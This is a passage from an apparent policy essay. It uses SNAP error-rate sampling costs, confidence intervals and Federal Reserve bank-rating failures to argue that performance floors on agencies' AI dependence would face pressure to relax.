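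The measured parts are also expensive. Kansas reviewers must check at least 1,020 payments a year, with interviews, to estimate one error rate. A smaller sample would save money, but the verdict could then depend on chance. If A's caseworkers got 72 of 100 test claims right, the 95 percent interval for their accuracy would be about 63 to 80 percent, so the agency could not be confident whether it had met a floor of 75 percent. With 1,020 claims and the same accuracy, the interval would be about 69 to 75 percent.

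A floor that most organizations fail may also not last. Only ten states had SNAP payment error rates below 6 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*, and USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62 percent. CBPP wants Congress to delay the penalties. At the Federal Reserve, the high number of failures became part of the case for relaxing the rule. The banks that failed had an average capital ratio about 3 percentage points higher than those that passed, which the Federal Reserve took as a possible sign that its ratings did not match banks' financial condition. One commenter replied that Congress treats good management and adequate capital as separate requirements. The reply is convincing because a grade for governance is supposed to find weaknesses that a capital ratio misses. Even so, a government that set floors for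 AI dependence should expect similar pressure to relax them if half of its agencies failed, particularly if their services were running smoothly.
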